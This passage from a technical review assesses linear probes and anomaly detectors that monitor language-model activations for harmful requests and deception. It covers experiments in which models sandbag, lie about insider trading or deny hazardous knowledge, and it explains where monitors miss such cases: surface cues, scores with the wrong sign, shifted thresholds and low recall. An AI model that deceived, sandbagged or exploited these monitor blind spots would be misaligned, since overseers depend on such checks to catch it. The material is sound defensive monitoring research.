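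Cho and colleagues used *distributed alignment search* to get an upper limit on the number of dimensions that carry the causal effect. The method takes one activation from a correct answer and one from an incorrect answer, and learns a small subspace in which swapping their coordinates reverses the predicted label. The best results came with one to five dimensions, so they conclude that the causal effect fits in at most five. But a peak at five dimensions doesn't prove that four would fail or that the model uses no others. In Llama-3.2-3B, the AUROC was nearly the same with three dimensions (0.944) as with 32 (0.935).

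### What was left after removing the harm direction

Llorente-Saguer removed the mean difference between harmful and benign prompts in four chat models and used the smoothed-AUROC method to fit a new direction. Before the removal, all the AUROCs were at least 0.98. Afterwards they depended on how the detector read the tokens:

| Model | Max-pooled over the raw prompt | Last token in chat format |
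|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.516 | 0.719 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.540 | 0.802 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.657 | 0.813 or 0.601 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.680 | 0.788 or 0.729 |

The average for max-pooled activations is 0.598. For the last token, the paper gives two different values each for Llama and Gemma in what appears to be the same test. The last-token average is 0.780 with the higher values and 0.713 with the lower ones. Llama is the only model for which the choice of value changes whether more signal survives at the last token than after max-pooling.

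Some information survives despite the theorem, partly because the test data include prompts from other sources, whose averages can differ along other directions. The theorem also covers convex losses such as log loss, and AUROC isn't one. Suppose every benign prompt scores 0, while harmful prompts score 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the other 10%. Both classes average 0, so no linear rescaling of the score beats a constant in log loss. But a harmful prompt outscores a benign one 90% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.9. Llorente-Saguer's fitting method searches for this kind of advantage. The information it found would be of little use to a monitor, though, because recall at 1% false positives fell to zero in several cases.

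The experiment could also understate what remains. Llorente-Saguer fitted the removed direction and its replacement to the same 200 prompts. After the removal, those prompts necessarily have equal class averages, even if harmful and benign requests in general don't. In the whitened model with 1,024 dimensions and 100 examples per class, the estimated direction would capture only 55% of the squared length of a shift of 5. Removing it would leave a shift of 3.4, which someone with plenty of new examples could use to catch 85% of harmful requests. The real error in the estimated direction was probably smaller, since the mean-difference detector stopped improving at about 50 examples per class. Refitting on new prompts would show how much this matters.

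### Two readings of the same layer

The direction to remove also depends on which tokens the detector reads. In the four chat models, Llorente-Saguer compared the direction fitted to max-pooled activations with the mean difference at the last token, for the same chat-formatted prompts and layer. The two directions were about 73 degrees apart, a squared cosine of roughly 0.09. Removing the last-token direction from max-pooled activations and refitting changed the AUROC by at most 0.020.

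Each direction still worked on the other kind of activations. The max-pooled direction had an average AUROC of 0.983 on last-token activations, and the last-token direction had an average of 0.940 on max-pooled ones. This is possible if the classes are far enough apart. In the whitened model, a direction 73 degrees from the mean difference keeps 29% of the shift between the classes, so a shift of 10 would still be 2.9 along that direction, which is enough for an AUROC of 0.98.

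Llorente-Saguer tested the optimised detector on four models from whose weights other developers had removed the refusal direction. Its AUROC changed by at most 0.007, and the study presents this as evidence that recognising harm is separate from refusing. But those detectors use max-pooled activations of the raw prompt, and in the removal experiment the mean difference for those activations kept at least 99% of its length after the last-token refusal direction was removed. The AUROC was therefore likely to fall very little whether or not the two processes are separate.

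### How "one" and "dozens" can both be right

After Shah and colleagues removed the directions of their harm probes, new probes were nearly as accurate, which suggests that many other directions also carry information about harmfulness. But when Llorente-Saguer removed one direction, max-pooled detection fell close to chance in two models, which suggests that only that direction carries it.

The studies removed different directions. Shah and colleagues projected out trained probes, each fitted to 20 prompts in 4,096 dimensions. With so few examples, much of each probe's direction is probably noise, and removing noise leaves the class averages almost as far apart as before. Llorente-Saguer projected out the mean difference itself, which makes the class averages of the fitting data equal in one step.

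A high removal count can therefore come from uneven noise, poorly estimated probes or a label with many classes, as well as from a signal that exists in several independent copies. For any yes/no label, the count is always one if the researcher removes the right direction and tests only linear probes. Neither count measures how many coordinates a monitor has to keep.

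## Testing compressed detectors on other kinds of harm and deception

A detector can fail on an unfamiliar kind of harm or deception even if the compressed activations still contain the information needed to detect it. The detector may weight the coordinates badly for the new cases, or it may rank them correctly but with scores that have all shifted, so the old threshold is in the wrong place. To distinguish these failures from a real loss of information, researchers can train a new detector on the same compressed activations, using labelled examples of the new kind. If the new detector works, the compression kept a usable signal, and the failure came from the old detector's weights or threshold.

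### From role-play to insider trading

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used four datasets from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. The training set, Roleplaying, puts the model in simple scenarios where it has an opportunity to lie. The three target sets are:

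- Insider Trading Report: the model plays a trader and decides whether to admit that it used inside information.
- Insider Trading Confirm: the model has hidden its use of inside information, and someone asks it to confirm that it used none.
- Sandbagging: instructions tell the model to underperform deliberately on some tasks.

The researchers averaged the layer-15 activations over each reply and kept the top 100 principal components of the Roleplaying data. After they dropped ambiguous replies, that dataset had 231 examples, which can span at most 230 components, so 100 is a large share of what the training data could provide. They then compared the AUROCs of probes trained on Roleplaying with those of probes trained on part of each target set and tested on the rest:

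| Probe | Insider Trading Report | Insider Trading Confirm | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Roleplaying, all 4,096 coordinates | 0.706 | 0.874 | 0.606 |
| Trained on the target set, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.950 | 0.869 |

The 100 components therefore contain enough information to separate deceptive from honest replies in all three target sets. This doesn't show that they contain a general signal of deception, because a probe trained on the Sandbagging data can also use quirks of that dataset, such as its wording.

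A two-coordinate version of the whitened model shows how a probe can miss a signal that is present. In the training data, deception shifts activations by 4 standard deviations along the first coordinate, which reflects a cue specific to role-play, and by 2 along the second, which reflects something all deception shares. In the new data, only the second shift remains. A probe fitted to the training data points along (4, 2), so it gives the cue twice the weight of the shared signal. Its AUROC is 0.999 on data like the training set and 0.74 on the new data. A probe that uses only the second coordinate has an AUROC of 0.92 on both, so deleting the first coordinate improves transfer even though it removes information about the training labels.

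### Choosing components with the answers in hand

Yoo and Skapars used a greedy search to look for components like the second coordinate. Starting with no components, the search tries adding each remaining one separately, fits a probe to the Roleplaying data in the resulting subspace, and measures the probe's AUROC on labelled examples from the target set. It keeps the component that raises the AUROC most, and repeats this until no component raises it by more than 0.001. The target labels affect only the choice of components, since the probe's weights are always fitted to the Roleplaying data. The researchers tested the result on target examples that the search hadn't used.

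On average, the search chose 15 components for Insider Trading Report, 8 for Insider Trading Confirm and 14 for Sandbagging. AUROC rose to 0.929 on Insider Trading Report and 0.832 on Sandbagging, closing 97% and 86% of the gap to the probes trained on the targets. The same number of top-variance components scored far lower on both. They matched the search only on Insider Trading Confirm, where the original probe already did fairly well.

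The search shows that a good subspace exists for each target, but it needs labelled examples, which a developer facing a novel harm doesn't have. Yoo and Skapars therefore call the search's score an upper bound.

The lists of chosen components also provide little evidence that all deception shares one subspace. The three lists contain 35 selections in total, and five components appear on two lists. Random lists of the same lengths, drawn from 100 components, would share about four. The two insider-trading sets have no chosen component in common, even though their scenarios are closely related. However, several different subsets may work equally well, so a small overlap doesn't rule out a shared subspace. The chosen components also don't tend to be those with the highest variance. Five of the 35 selections are among the top 20 components by variance, compared with the seven expected by chance.

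Two simpler rules for selecting components failed. Keeping the components that a Roleplaying probe weights most heavily gave about the same transfer as keeping all of them. Keeping those that a probe trained on the target dataset weights most heavily worked on Insider Trading Report but gave an AUROC below 0.5 on Sandbagging. The second rule can fail even though it uses target labels, because a component can separate deceptive from honest replies in opposite directions in the two datasets, and weights fitted to Roleplaying then have the wrong sign. A component is useful for transfer only if it separates the replies in the same direction in both datasets, which can't be determined from either dataset alone.

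### Letting a language model choose

Yoo and Skapars also tried to choose components without target data. For each component, they showed GPT-5-mini the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring Roleplaying examples. They asked it to describe the contrast and rate from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere, and told it to give surface cues low ratings. No component got more than 6. They ran the procedure twice and kept the 19 components that got a 6 both times. One contrast that got a 6 was between denying or deflecting and giving details.

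A probe restricted to these 19 components had an AUROC of 0.881 on Insider Trading Report and 0.662 on Sandbagging, achieving 78% and 25% of the greedy search's improvement, respectively. It beat probes restricted to the top 19 components by variance or to the 81 components the judge had rejected. A comparison with random sets of 19 would show more clearly how much the judge's descriptions contributed.

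Even the better result would make a weak monitor. If the scores for honest and deceptive replies follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.881 corresponds to a recall of about 26% at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 6% for the original probe's 0.706 and 40% for the greedy search's 0.929. The datasets are too small to check these estimates directly, since 1% of the 194 honest replies in Insider Trading Report is about two.

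### Matching the probe to the lie

A developer can also change the direction by changing the contrast in the training data. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B-it factual statements as if they were its own replies, preceded by a system prompt telling it to be honest or deceptive. They trained the probe to classify which prompt the model had received from its activations. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the statement was true.

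They wrote pairs of prompts for 16 types of deception, including white lies, concealment and bluffing, as well as general pairs with varied wording. Averaged over ten test datasets, the results were:

| Prompt pair used for training | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard honest/deceptive pair | 0.689 |
| Best single pair, chosen on separate validation examples | 0.721 |
| Best type-specific pair for each dataset, chosen with hindsight | 0.797 |

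Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. As with Yoo and Skapars, the activations contain enough information to separate the classes, but a direction fitted on a different dataset misses much of it.

The gain of 0.108 from type-specific probes depends on choosing the best probe after seeing the test results. When the researchers chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the gain isn't mostly luck. But choosing a probe this way requires labelled examples from the target. A fairer test of prior knowledge used synthetic scenarios for each type of deception. The matching probe ranked in the top three of 16 for half the types, compared with three types expected by chance, and it beat the standard probe for 12 types. Knowing the type in advance therefore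 helps, but less reliably than Natarajan and colleagues suggest when they say that the best performance found in hindsight is achievable.

In a separate analysis of 2,000 probes, the choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while layer, training facts and token selection together explained about 6%. A repeat of the analysis on Llama-3.3-70B put the prompt pair's share at 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, and the layers they tried in Gemma (20, 25 and 31) were fairly close together. All the probes reduced the activation to one number, so the large differences in AUROC came from which number each probe computed.

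Detecting 16 types of deception may not require 16 separate scores. Natarajan and colleagues grouped the probes by how closely their scores agreed and found four clusters, apart from the control probes. Six probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and forgery, were nearly interchangeable, with pairwise correlations of 0.84 to 0.97. The probe for counterfeiting was alone in its cluster. A natural next step would be to test a monitor with one probe per cluster, but the researchers leave combinations of probes to future work.

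### When the score has the wrong sign

More complex detectors don't solve the problem. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained several kinds of probe on examples that included fabrication, omission and exaggeration, and tested them on four other kinds of lie by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The lies were false claims about being human or an AI, denials of knowing a user's gender, wrong answers to questions about hazardous topics, and denials of knowing how to do something hazardous. The average AUROCs over two layers were:

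| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.41 |
| Logistic regression | 0.47 |
| Two-dimensional truth–polarity plane | 0.48 |
| Quadratic, with interactions between coordinates | 0.42 |
| Trained within each test set, on different tokens | 0.93 |

The ceiling of 0.93 doesn't show that the activations of the original reply contained the signal. For those probes, the researchers appended the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the answer "No", and read the activation there.

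Scores far below 0.5 are better evidence that compression preserved information about deception. On denials of hazardous knowledge, logistic regression had AUROCs of 0.14 and 0.13 at the two layers. It ranked lies below honest answers about 87% of the time, so reversing its sign would give an AUROC of about 0.87. Reversing the sign in every case where this probe scored below 0.5 would raise its average from 0.47 to 0.73. That average is inflated because choosing when to reverse the sign requires the test labels and can only raise the score, but an AUROC of 0.13 still shows a strong separation between lies and honest answers. The single number kept the distinction, but the probe learned the wrong sign for it from the training data.

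Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents plain fabrication and safety-driven denial in opposite ways. A simpler possible explanation is that the direction partly tracks harmful content. The honest answers in this test admit to hazardous knowledge and the deceptive ones deny having it, so such a direction would also score the honest answers as more deceptive.

The direction trained on the full mixture of fabrication, omission and exaggeration was not the best on any test set, and the best single type of lie to train on varied between sets. Using sparse autoencoder features didn't help much either. In Gemma-2-27B, logistic regression averaged 0.50 on ordinary activations and 0.48 on the autoencoder's 131,072 features.

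### Lies on request and lies without one

Researchers can produce as many instructed lies as they need by telling a model to lie. Spontaneous lies are harder to collect but matter more for monitoring. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The prompts for spontaneous lies gave the model an incentive to lie but did not tell it to.

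A probe trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.981 on new spontaneous examples and 0.999 on instructed ones. A probe trained on instructed deception reached only 0.918 on spontaneous examples, even with the best combination of training and test tokens. The cosine similarity between the two settings' mean-difference directions was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission.

Luikham suggests that training on subtler examples produces a more general probe. But instructed lies may simply be easier to detect with any related direction. Suppose that, in the whitened model, spontaneous deception shifts activations by 3 and instructed deception by 10, with a cosine of 0.5 between the shifts. Each direction then keeps half of the other shift. Even so, the spontaneous direction has an AUROC of 0.98 on spontaneous lies and above 0.999 on instructed ones, while the instructed direction has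 an AUROC of 0.86 on spontaneous lies. The gap on spontaneous lies is larger at a 1% false positive rate, where the spontaneous direction detects 75% of them and the instructed direction detects 20%.

Probes that also classified the type of lie transferred much worse. When Luikham trained one on instructed examples, it correctly labelled 99.5% of honest replies in the spontaneous data but only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions. Training on spontaneous examples raised accuracy to 93% for fabrications and 77% for omissions.

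### Harmful requests from another source

The largest failures in this literature involve harmful requests. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using benign examples from Alpaca and harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Accuracy was above 98% on new examples from the same sources. Wang and colleagues report drops of 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets, but accuracy fell much more on harmful prompts than on benign ones. It fell by 4 to 21 points on Dolly, a benign set, and by 56 to 99 points on HarmBench and AdvBench, with one probe recognising none of the HarmBench prompts as harmful.

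Accuracy at a fixed threshold can't show why the probes failed. Suppose that average benign and harmful scores are 5 standard deviations apart on data from the probe's training source, and the threshold is halfway between them, which gives an accuracy of 99.4%. If the harmful prompts in a new dataset average only 1 standard deviation above the old benign average, the probe catches 7% of them. The probe's direction might barely separate harmful from benign prompts in the new source, or all prompts there might score 4 standard deviations lower, in which case lowering the threshold by the same amount would restore the 99.4% accuracy. HarmBench and AdvBench contain no benign prompts from the same source, so these tests can't distinguish the two explanations.

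The training data probably contributed too. The harmful training sets consist largely of questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe that detected questions would do well on data like its training data but classify most of the harmful test prompts as benign.

Wang and colleagues directly tested whether probes rely on surface cues. They had GPT-4o replace the dangerous content of harmful prompts while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original harmful prompts correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these cleaned prompts as benign. After GPT-4o rephrased the cleaned prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also misclassified as harmful 40% to 80% of XSTest's benign prompts, which contain alarming words.

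This is strong evidence that the probes relied on phrasing and vocabulary. The activations may still contain a better signal of harm, because the training data had no benign prompts phrased like harmful ones, so training didn't penalise probes for relying on phrasing. Three of the models were right at least 96.5% of the time when asked directly whether prompts from four of the datasets were safe. These models can therefore distinguish safe prompts from harmful ones, although they may not do so by the last token of an ordinary prompt.

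Other studies found much smaller losses. Llorente-Saguer's fitted directions averaged an AUROC of 0.98 on test data that included prompts from other sources. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, including jailbreaks and prompt injections (text that tries to hijack a model's instructions), and held out one dataset at a time. *Prompted to Discriminate*, which Fomin co-wrote, reports that AUROC was 8 to 16 points lower than in ordinary cross-validation, and that dataset-specific shortcuts visible in sparse autoencoder features didn't causally explain this gap.

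Training on several sources should help because the cues peculiar to each one partly average out. In an extension of the earlier two-coordinate example, each source has its own cue of size 4 on a separate axis, and all sources share the signal of size 2. A mean-difference probe trained on one source has an AUROC of 0.74 on a new source. A probe trained on eight sources has an AUROC of 0.88 on a new source and 0.96 on the eight it was trained on. Adding more sources can't raise the AUROC on a new source above 0.92, the value for the shared signal alone.

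### Asking the model to classify first

*Prompted to Discriminate* describes a remedy that changes the activation instead of the probe. The monitor appends a short instruction to the user's message, asking the model to begin its reply by naming the class of the input, and reads the activation at the end of that instruction. It then removes the instruction, so the model's actual reply doesn't change. One version names the classes "malicious" and "benign", and another uses the meaningless labels "A" and "B". The table shows AUROC and recall at 1% false positives, averaged over nine held-out datasets:

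| Model | No instruction | Labels "A" and "B" | Labels "malicious" and "benign" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.897, 31% | 0.934, 22% | 0.936, 51% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.917, 18% | 0.944, 35% | 0.949, 42% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.942, 30% | 0.953, 34% | 0.947, 35% |

In Llama, the real labels improve both AUROC and recall, though the probe still misses about half of the harmful prompts. The meaningless labels improve AUROC almost as much but reduce recall. Recall also varies widely between datasets. With the real labels, Gemma's ranges from 4% on Mosscap, a set of prompt injections, to 84% on AdvBench.

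The study also measured how well a single mean-difference direction from the other attack sources transfers to a new one. In Gemma without the instruction, directions from different sources had an average cosine of 0.18, and the transfer AUROC was 0.74. With the instruction, the cosine rose to 0.90 and the AUROC to about 0.93. If all pairs among nine directions had these cosines, the share of their squared length along one axis would rise from 27% to 91%. An instruction can therefore greatly change how many dimensions harmful requests occupy, even though the model's weights stay the same. In Llama and Qwen, the single direction already transferred with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.96, which left less room for the instruction to improve transfer.

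### The same requests in other languages

Translating a request changes its wording but not the kind of harm involved. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) studied three chat models with prompts in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 88% of harmful prompts in ten languages with plenty of training data, but only 44% in six with little, such as Swahili and Khmer.

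The information needed to detect harm mostly survived. A mean-difference direction computed from the ten well-resourced languages had an AUROC above 0.85 in most of the other languages. But harmful prompts in the less-resourced languages got lower scores, so a threshold set on the well-resourced ones missed too many of them. One or two labelled examples per class in the new language were often enough to choose a better threshold. Every language used translations of the same prompts. The harmful ones came largely from AdvBench and similar datasets and the benign ones from Alpaca, so the direction may also be detecting differences in style that survived translation.

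Aziz and colleagues also tried a ten-dimensional subspace. They computed a harm direction for each of ten well-resourced languages, took the top ten singular vectors of these directions, and trained a logistic regression on the resulting coordinates. This subspace contains all ten harm directions, and the classifier can weight them separately. The classifier beat a random direction in all three models whenever it had any target-language examples for calibration.

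The subspace's advantage over a single harm direction didn't carry over to every model on two new benchmarks, MultiJail and IndoSafety. The single direction, with one calibration example per class, did best in Qwen and Gemma. Gemma's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts) was 0.933 on MultiJail and 0.902 on IndoSafety. Llama did better with the subspace, but reached only 0.765 and 0.713. On IndoSafety, most of the remaining errors involved privacy leaks, misleading information and overreliance on chatbots, which are less explicit than requests for weapons or help with crimes.

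*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) also suggests that languages share harmfulness subspaces only to a limited extent. It measured angles of 40 to 65 degrees between the English subspace and those of well-resourced languages, and close to 90 degrees for the least-resourced languages.

### When discarding a cue pays

Yoo and Skapars argue that compression can make a detector more robust by removing surface cues. The two-coordinate example shows when this works. Let the training data have a cue of size $a$ and a shared signal of size $b$, and let the cue have size $c$ in the new data. The full probe separates the new classes by $(ac + b^2)/\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$ standard deviations, and a probe without the cue separates them by $b$. Discarding the cue therefore helps when

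$$c < \frac{b\left(\sqrt{a^2+b^2}-b\right)}{a}.$$

With $a = 4$ and $b = 2$, the limit is about 1.24, so discarding the cue improves detection if less than 31% of its strength remains in the new data. If the cue keeps its full strength, discarding it lowers recall from 98% to 37% at a 1% false positive rate.

The cue is hard to identify. Compression that ranks components by variance cannot identify it and may keep the wrong coordinates. When Wang and colleagues plotted activations using principal components, harmful prompts and their cleaned versions fell in the same clusters, so the plotted components mostly reflected sentence structure. Compression guided by labels from a single source also tends to keep the cue, because the cue helps predict those labels.

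Data from several sources, or a judge that can describe the components, offer some evidence about which coordinates to drop, but a coordinate that looks superficial may still be useful for detecting the next kind of deception. In the study by Yoo and Skapars, the greedy search picked one component for both Insider Trading Report and Sandbagging, although the language model had rated it 3 out of 10 because it seemed mainly to contrast talk of medical leave with talk of project status.

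## Anomaly detectors and the dimensions in which unfamiliar inputs stand out

Developers fit an anomaly detector to benign activations alone, and it flags activations that differ from them. Because it uses no examples of harm or deception, it can't learn misleading cues from a particular harmful dataset, but its training data also doesn't show which kinds of unfamiliarity matter. How well it detects an unanticipated harm depends on how its score weights the dimensions of the activation.

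### Three ways to score unfamiliarity

The most common score is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far an activation $x$ lies from the benign average $\mu$ in units of the benign spread. If $\Sigma$ is the benign covariance matrix, $y_i$ the position of $x - \mu$ along the $i$-th principal component and $\lambda_i$ the benign variance along that component, then

$$D^2 = (x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu) = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

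Suppose benign activations have two coordinates that average zero, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. The point (15, 0) has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.5 and the point (0, 4) has a distance of 4, although (15, 0) is much farther from the mean in Euclidean distance. If the benign data are Gaussian, 1% of them lie beyond a Mahalanobis distance of 3.03, so a detector with that threshold flags only (0, 4). Dividing each squared coordinate by its variance $\lambda_i$ gives every component the same influence on benign scores, however little the data vary along it. With thousands of components, the benign variation in the squared distance hides a moderate shift.

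A *reconstruction error* detector compresses an activation, restores it and measures the difference from the original. If the compression keeps the top $k$ principal components, the squared error is the sum of $y_i^2$ over all the other components, so the score depends only on what the compression discarded. In the example, keeping the first component gives (0, 4) an error of 4. Both (15, 0) and (60, 0) have an error of zero, even though (60, 0) is six standard deviations from the average.

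Scores based on *local density* compare a point with its neighbours instead of with one overall average. The *local outlier factor*, for example, compares the density of benign data around a new point with the density around its nearest benign neighbours. Suppose the benign data form two clusters centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0), each with a standard deviation of 1. The point (0, 0) is at the overall average, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero. But it is ten standard deviations from either cluster's centre, and a local-density score would flag it.

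### Unfamiliar images and the components a classifier ignores

Low-variance principal components can be important for detecting anomalous inputs to image classifiers. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) studies a network trained to recognise ten kinds of object. Kamoi and Kobayashi ranked the principal components of the 512 activations in the network's last hidden layer by variance, then used different subsets of them to classify familiar images and to detect unfamiliar ones (photographs of house numbers).

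| Components used | Accuracy at classifying familiar images | AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 94.1% | 0.939 |
| First 9 | 94.1% | 0.881 |
| Remaining 503 | 20.5% | 0.941 |

The first nine components contain all the information needed for classification, which fits the theory for known classes because the averages of ten classes span at most nine dimensions. The other 503 components are nearly useless for classification, where guessing would score 10%, but they detect unfamiliar images as well as all 512 do. Compressing the activations to the first nine components would therefore make anomaly detection clearly worse without reducing classification accuracy.

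The top nine components still reach 0.881, so unfamiliar images stand out there too. Training on ten labels also pushes a classifier to suppress variation that doesn't help separate the classes, which may leave unusually little variation in its small components for familiar images. A language model has to predict every kind of text, so its small components may contain more ordinary variation.

### When a small component is the more sensitive one

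*Which principal components are most sensitive to distributional changes?* (Tveten, 2019) analyses this question for two variables with equal variance and correlation $\rho$. The principal components are, up to scale, the sum and difference of the variables, and for positive $\rho$ their variances are $1+\rho$ and $1-\rho$ respectively.

With a correlation of 0.8, the two components have variances of 1.8 and 0.2. If one variable shifts by 2, each component moves by 1.41, which is 1.05 standard deviations along the large component and 3.16 along the small one. At a 1% false-positive rate, a detector that tests for this shift catches 10% of cases using the large component and 80% using the small one. But if both variables shift by 2 in the same direction, the large component moves by 2.11 standard deviations and the small one doesn't move at all.

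For this correlation, the small component is more sensitive unless the two variables shift in the same direction by amounts within a factor of two of each other. (The paper's general condition has $4/|\rho|$ where the algebra gives $2/|\rho|$, but the special cases Tveten draws from it hold either way.) The small component is also more sensitive whenever the variance of one variable increases, but the large component is usually more sensitive when one variance decreases.

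Tveten then simulated changes in 20 and 100 dimensions with randomly drawn correlations. On average, the components with the least variance were the most sensitive to changes in mean, variance and correlation, though results varied widely from case to case. These random changes did not tend to follow the directions in which the data already varied. The shift caused by a harmful request might, because harmful requests can differ from ordinary ones in topic and tone, which also vary a lot among ordinary requests. A low-variance component is sensitive only to the part of that shift that lies along it.

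### Comparing each reply with similar safe replies

The most detailed test of this approach on language models is by Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. They recorded the activation at the last token of each reply from six chat models with 1.5 to 26 billion parameters. For each model, they fitted their detectors to 80% of about 206,000 safe examples, which included maths, code, general instructions and correct refusals. The harmful test data came from BeaverTails (requests for harmful content), ToxiGen (hateful language) and HarmBench prompts disguised by eight attack methods.

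Their simpler method works as follows:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the safe activations.
2. Group the safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters with similar features.
3. Select the 25 to 400 features that are active most often across all the safe data. This selection is the *mask*.
4. Match a new reply to the cluster with the nearest centre, using all 16,384 features.
5. Add up the differences between the reply and that centre over the masked features.

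If $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, $\mu_{c,j}$ its average in the nearest cluster $c$ and $S$ the mask, the score is

$$s(x) = \sum_{j \in S}\lvert z_j(x) - \mu_{c,j}\rvert.$$

A more elaborate method learns a separate mask for each cluster, in most models also adjusts the autoencoder slightly for each cluster, and uses the reconstruction error as its score. The table shows AUROC and recall at 5% false positives, each averaged over the three kinds of harmful data:

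| Model | Shared mask | Learned masks | Mahalanobis distance | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.762, 29% | 0.794, 36% | 0.756, 26% | 0.982, 88% |
| Ministral-8B | 0.914, 68% | 0.896, 69% | 0.892, 46% | 0.993, 96% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.937, 46% | 0.912, 45% | 0.913, 41% | 0.972, 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.915, 43% | 0.917, 58% | 0.914, 46% | 0.993, 96% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.900, 54% | 0.919, 72% | 0.843, 42% | 0.990, 95% |
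| Gemma-4-26B | 0.856, 26% | 0.904, 64% | 0.901, 64% | 0.983, 94% |

Detectors trained without any harmful examples rank harmful replies well above safe ones in the five larger models. But they miss about a third to three quarters of the harmful replies, even at a 5% false-positive rate, compared with the 1% used elsewhere. The supervised probe does far better because it was trained on the same kinds of harm that appear in the test, which wouldn't be possible for a novel harm.

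Plain Mahalanobis distance does nearly as well without an autoencoder, clusters or a mask. Its average AUROC in the five larger models is 0.893, compared with 0.904 for the shared mask and 0.909 for the learned masks. A Gaussian mixture fitted to the raw activations reaches 0.903. Chen and colleagues argue that any successful detector must exploit local structure, either by design or implicitly. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Mahalanobis result, because the method uses one mean and one covariance matrix for all the safe data.

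### Does a single compression fail?

Chen and colleagues also tested two methods that train a network to compress activations. *Deep SVDD* maps every safe activation as close as possible to one point in a space of 16 to 128 dimensions. Its AUROC averages 0.49 across the five larger models, no better than guessing. *CVDD*, which uses several points instead of one, averages 0.69. Chen and colleagues conclude that a single compression for all inputs loses the structure that anomaly detection needs.

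Chen and colleagues' own results complicate this conclusion, because their shared mask is also a single compression for all inputs and does well with as few as 25 features in Gemma. When they gave each cluster its own mask of the features most often active there, average AUROC fell from 0.904 to 0.790. Deep SVDD's failure may be due more to its training objective than to the number of dimensions. A network trained to bring all safe activations close to one point can do so by discarding the information that distinguishes them from each other, which can include information that would distinguish a harmful activation.

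The best mask size differs greatly between models. These are the AUROCs with 100 clusters:

| Features kept | Ministral-8B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-oss-20B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.654 | 0.805 | 0.383 | 0.863 | 0.801 |
| 50 | 0.667 | 0.701 | 0.378 | 0.875 | 0.820 |
| 100 | 0.729 | 0.702 | 0.793 | 0.832 | 0.729 |
| 200 | 0.768 | 0.929 | 0.915 | 0.748 | 0.549 |
| 400 | 0.817 | 0.937 | 0.915 | 0.748 | 0.684 |
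| 1,600 | 0.858 | 0.937 | 0.915 | 0.748 | 0.701 |

The detector for GPT-oss works best with 50 features, but with that many the one for Qwen3 tends to rank harmful replies as more normal than safe ones. In Llama and Qwen3, going beyond 400 features changes nothing, probably because the extra features are so rarely active. The mask helps substantially only in GPT-oss and Gemma, where removing it and choosing the best number of clusters again lowers AUROC by 0.119 and 0.090. The same change shifts AUROC by at most 0.014 in the other four models.

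This sensitivity weakens the claim that the method needs no harmful data. Chen and colleagues chose the mask size and the number of clusters by AUROC, which they could compute only with labelled harmful examples. A developer without such examples wouldn't know whether to keep 50 features or 400. With its usual mask, Ministral's AUROC also falls from 0.914 with 50 clusters to 0.767 with 25 and 0.768 with 100. The competing methods had the same advantage, so the comparison between them is still fair.

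### How a few dimensions can be enough locally

Suppose a model writes code, recipes and poems, and its activations vary only along the first axis for safe code, the second for safe recipes and the third for safe poems. Describing any one kind of reply takes one dimension, but describing all three takes three. A hundred kinds of reply that each vary along twenty axes of their own would take two thousand.

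To measure this effect, Chen and colleagues counted the principal components needed to account for 90% of the variance among safe examples. For the clusters, they used only the features most often active in each one:

| Model | All safe data, all features | All safe data, shared mask | Typical cluster, its own mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 72 | 51 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43 | 41 | 20 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 78 | 18 | 17.5 |

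The safe data as a whole need only two to four and a half times as many dimensions as individual clusters, far less than the hundredfold difference in the invented example. The 90% criterion also ignores the smallest components, where unfamiliar images stood out in Kamoi and Kobayashi's work.

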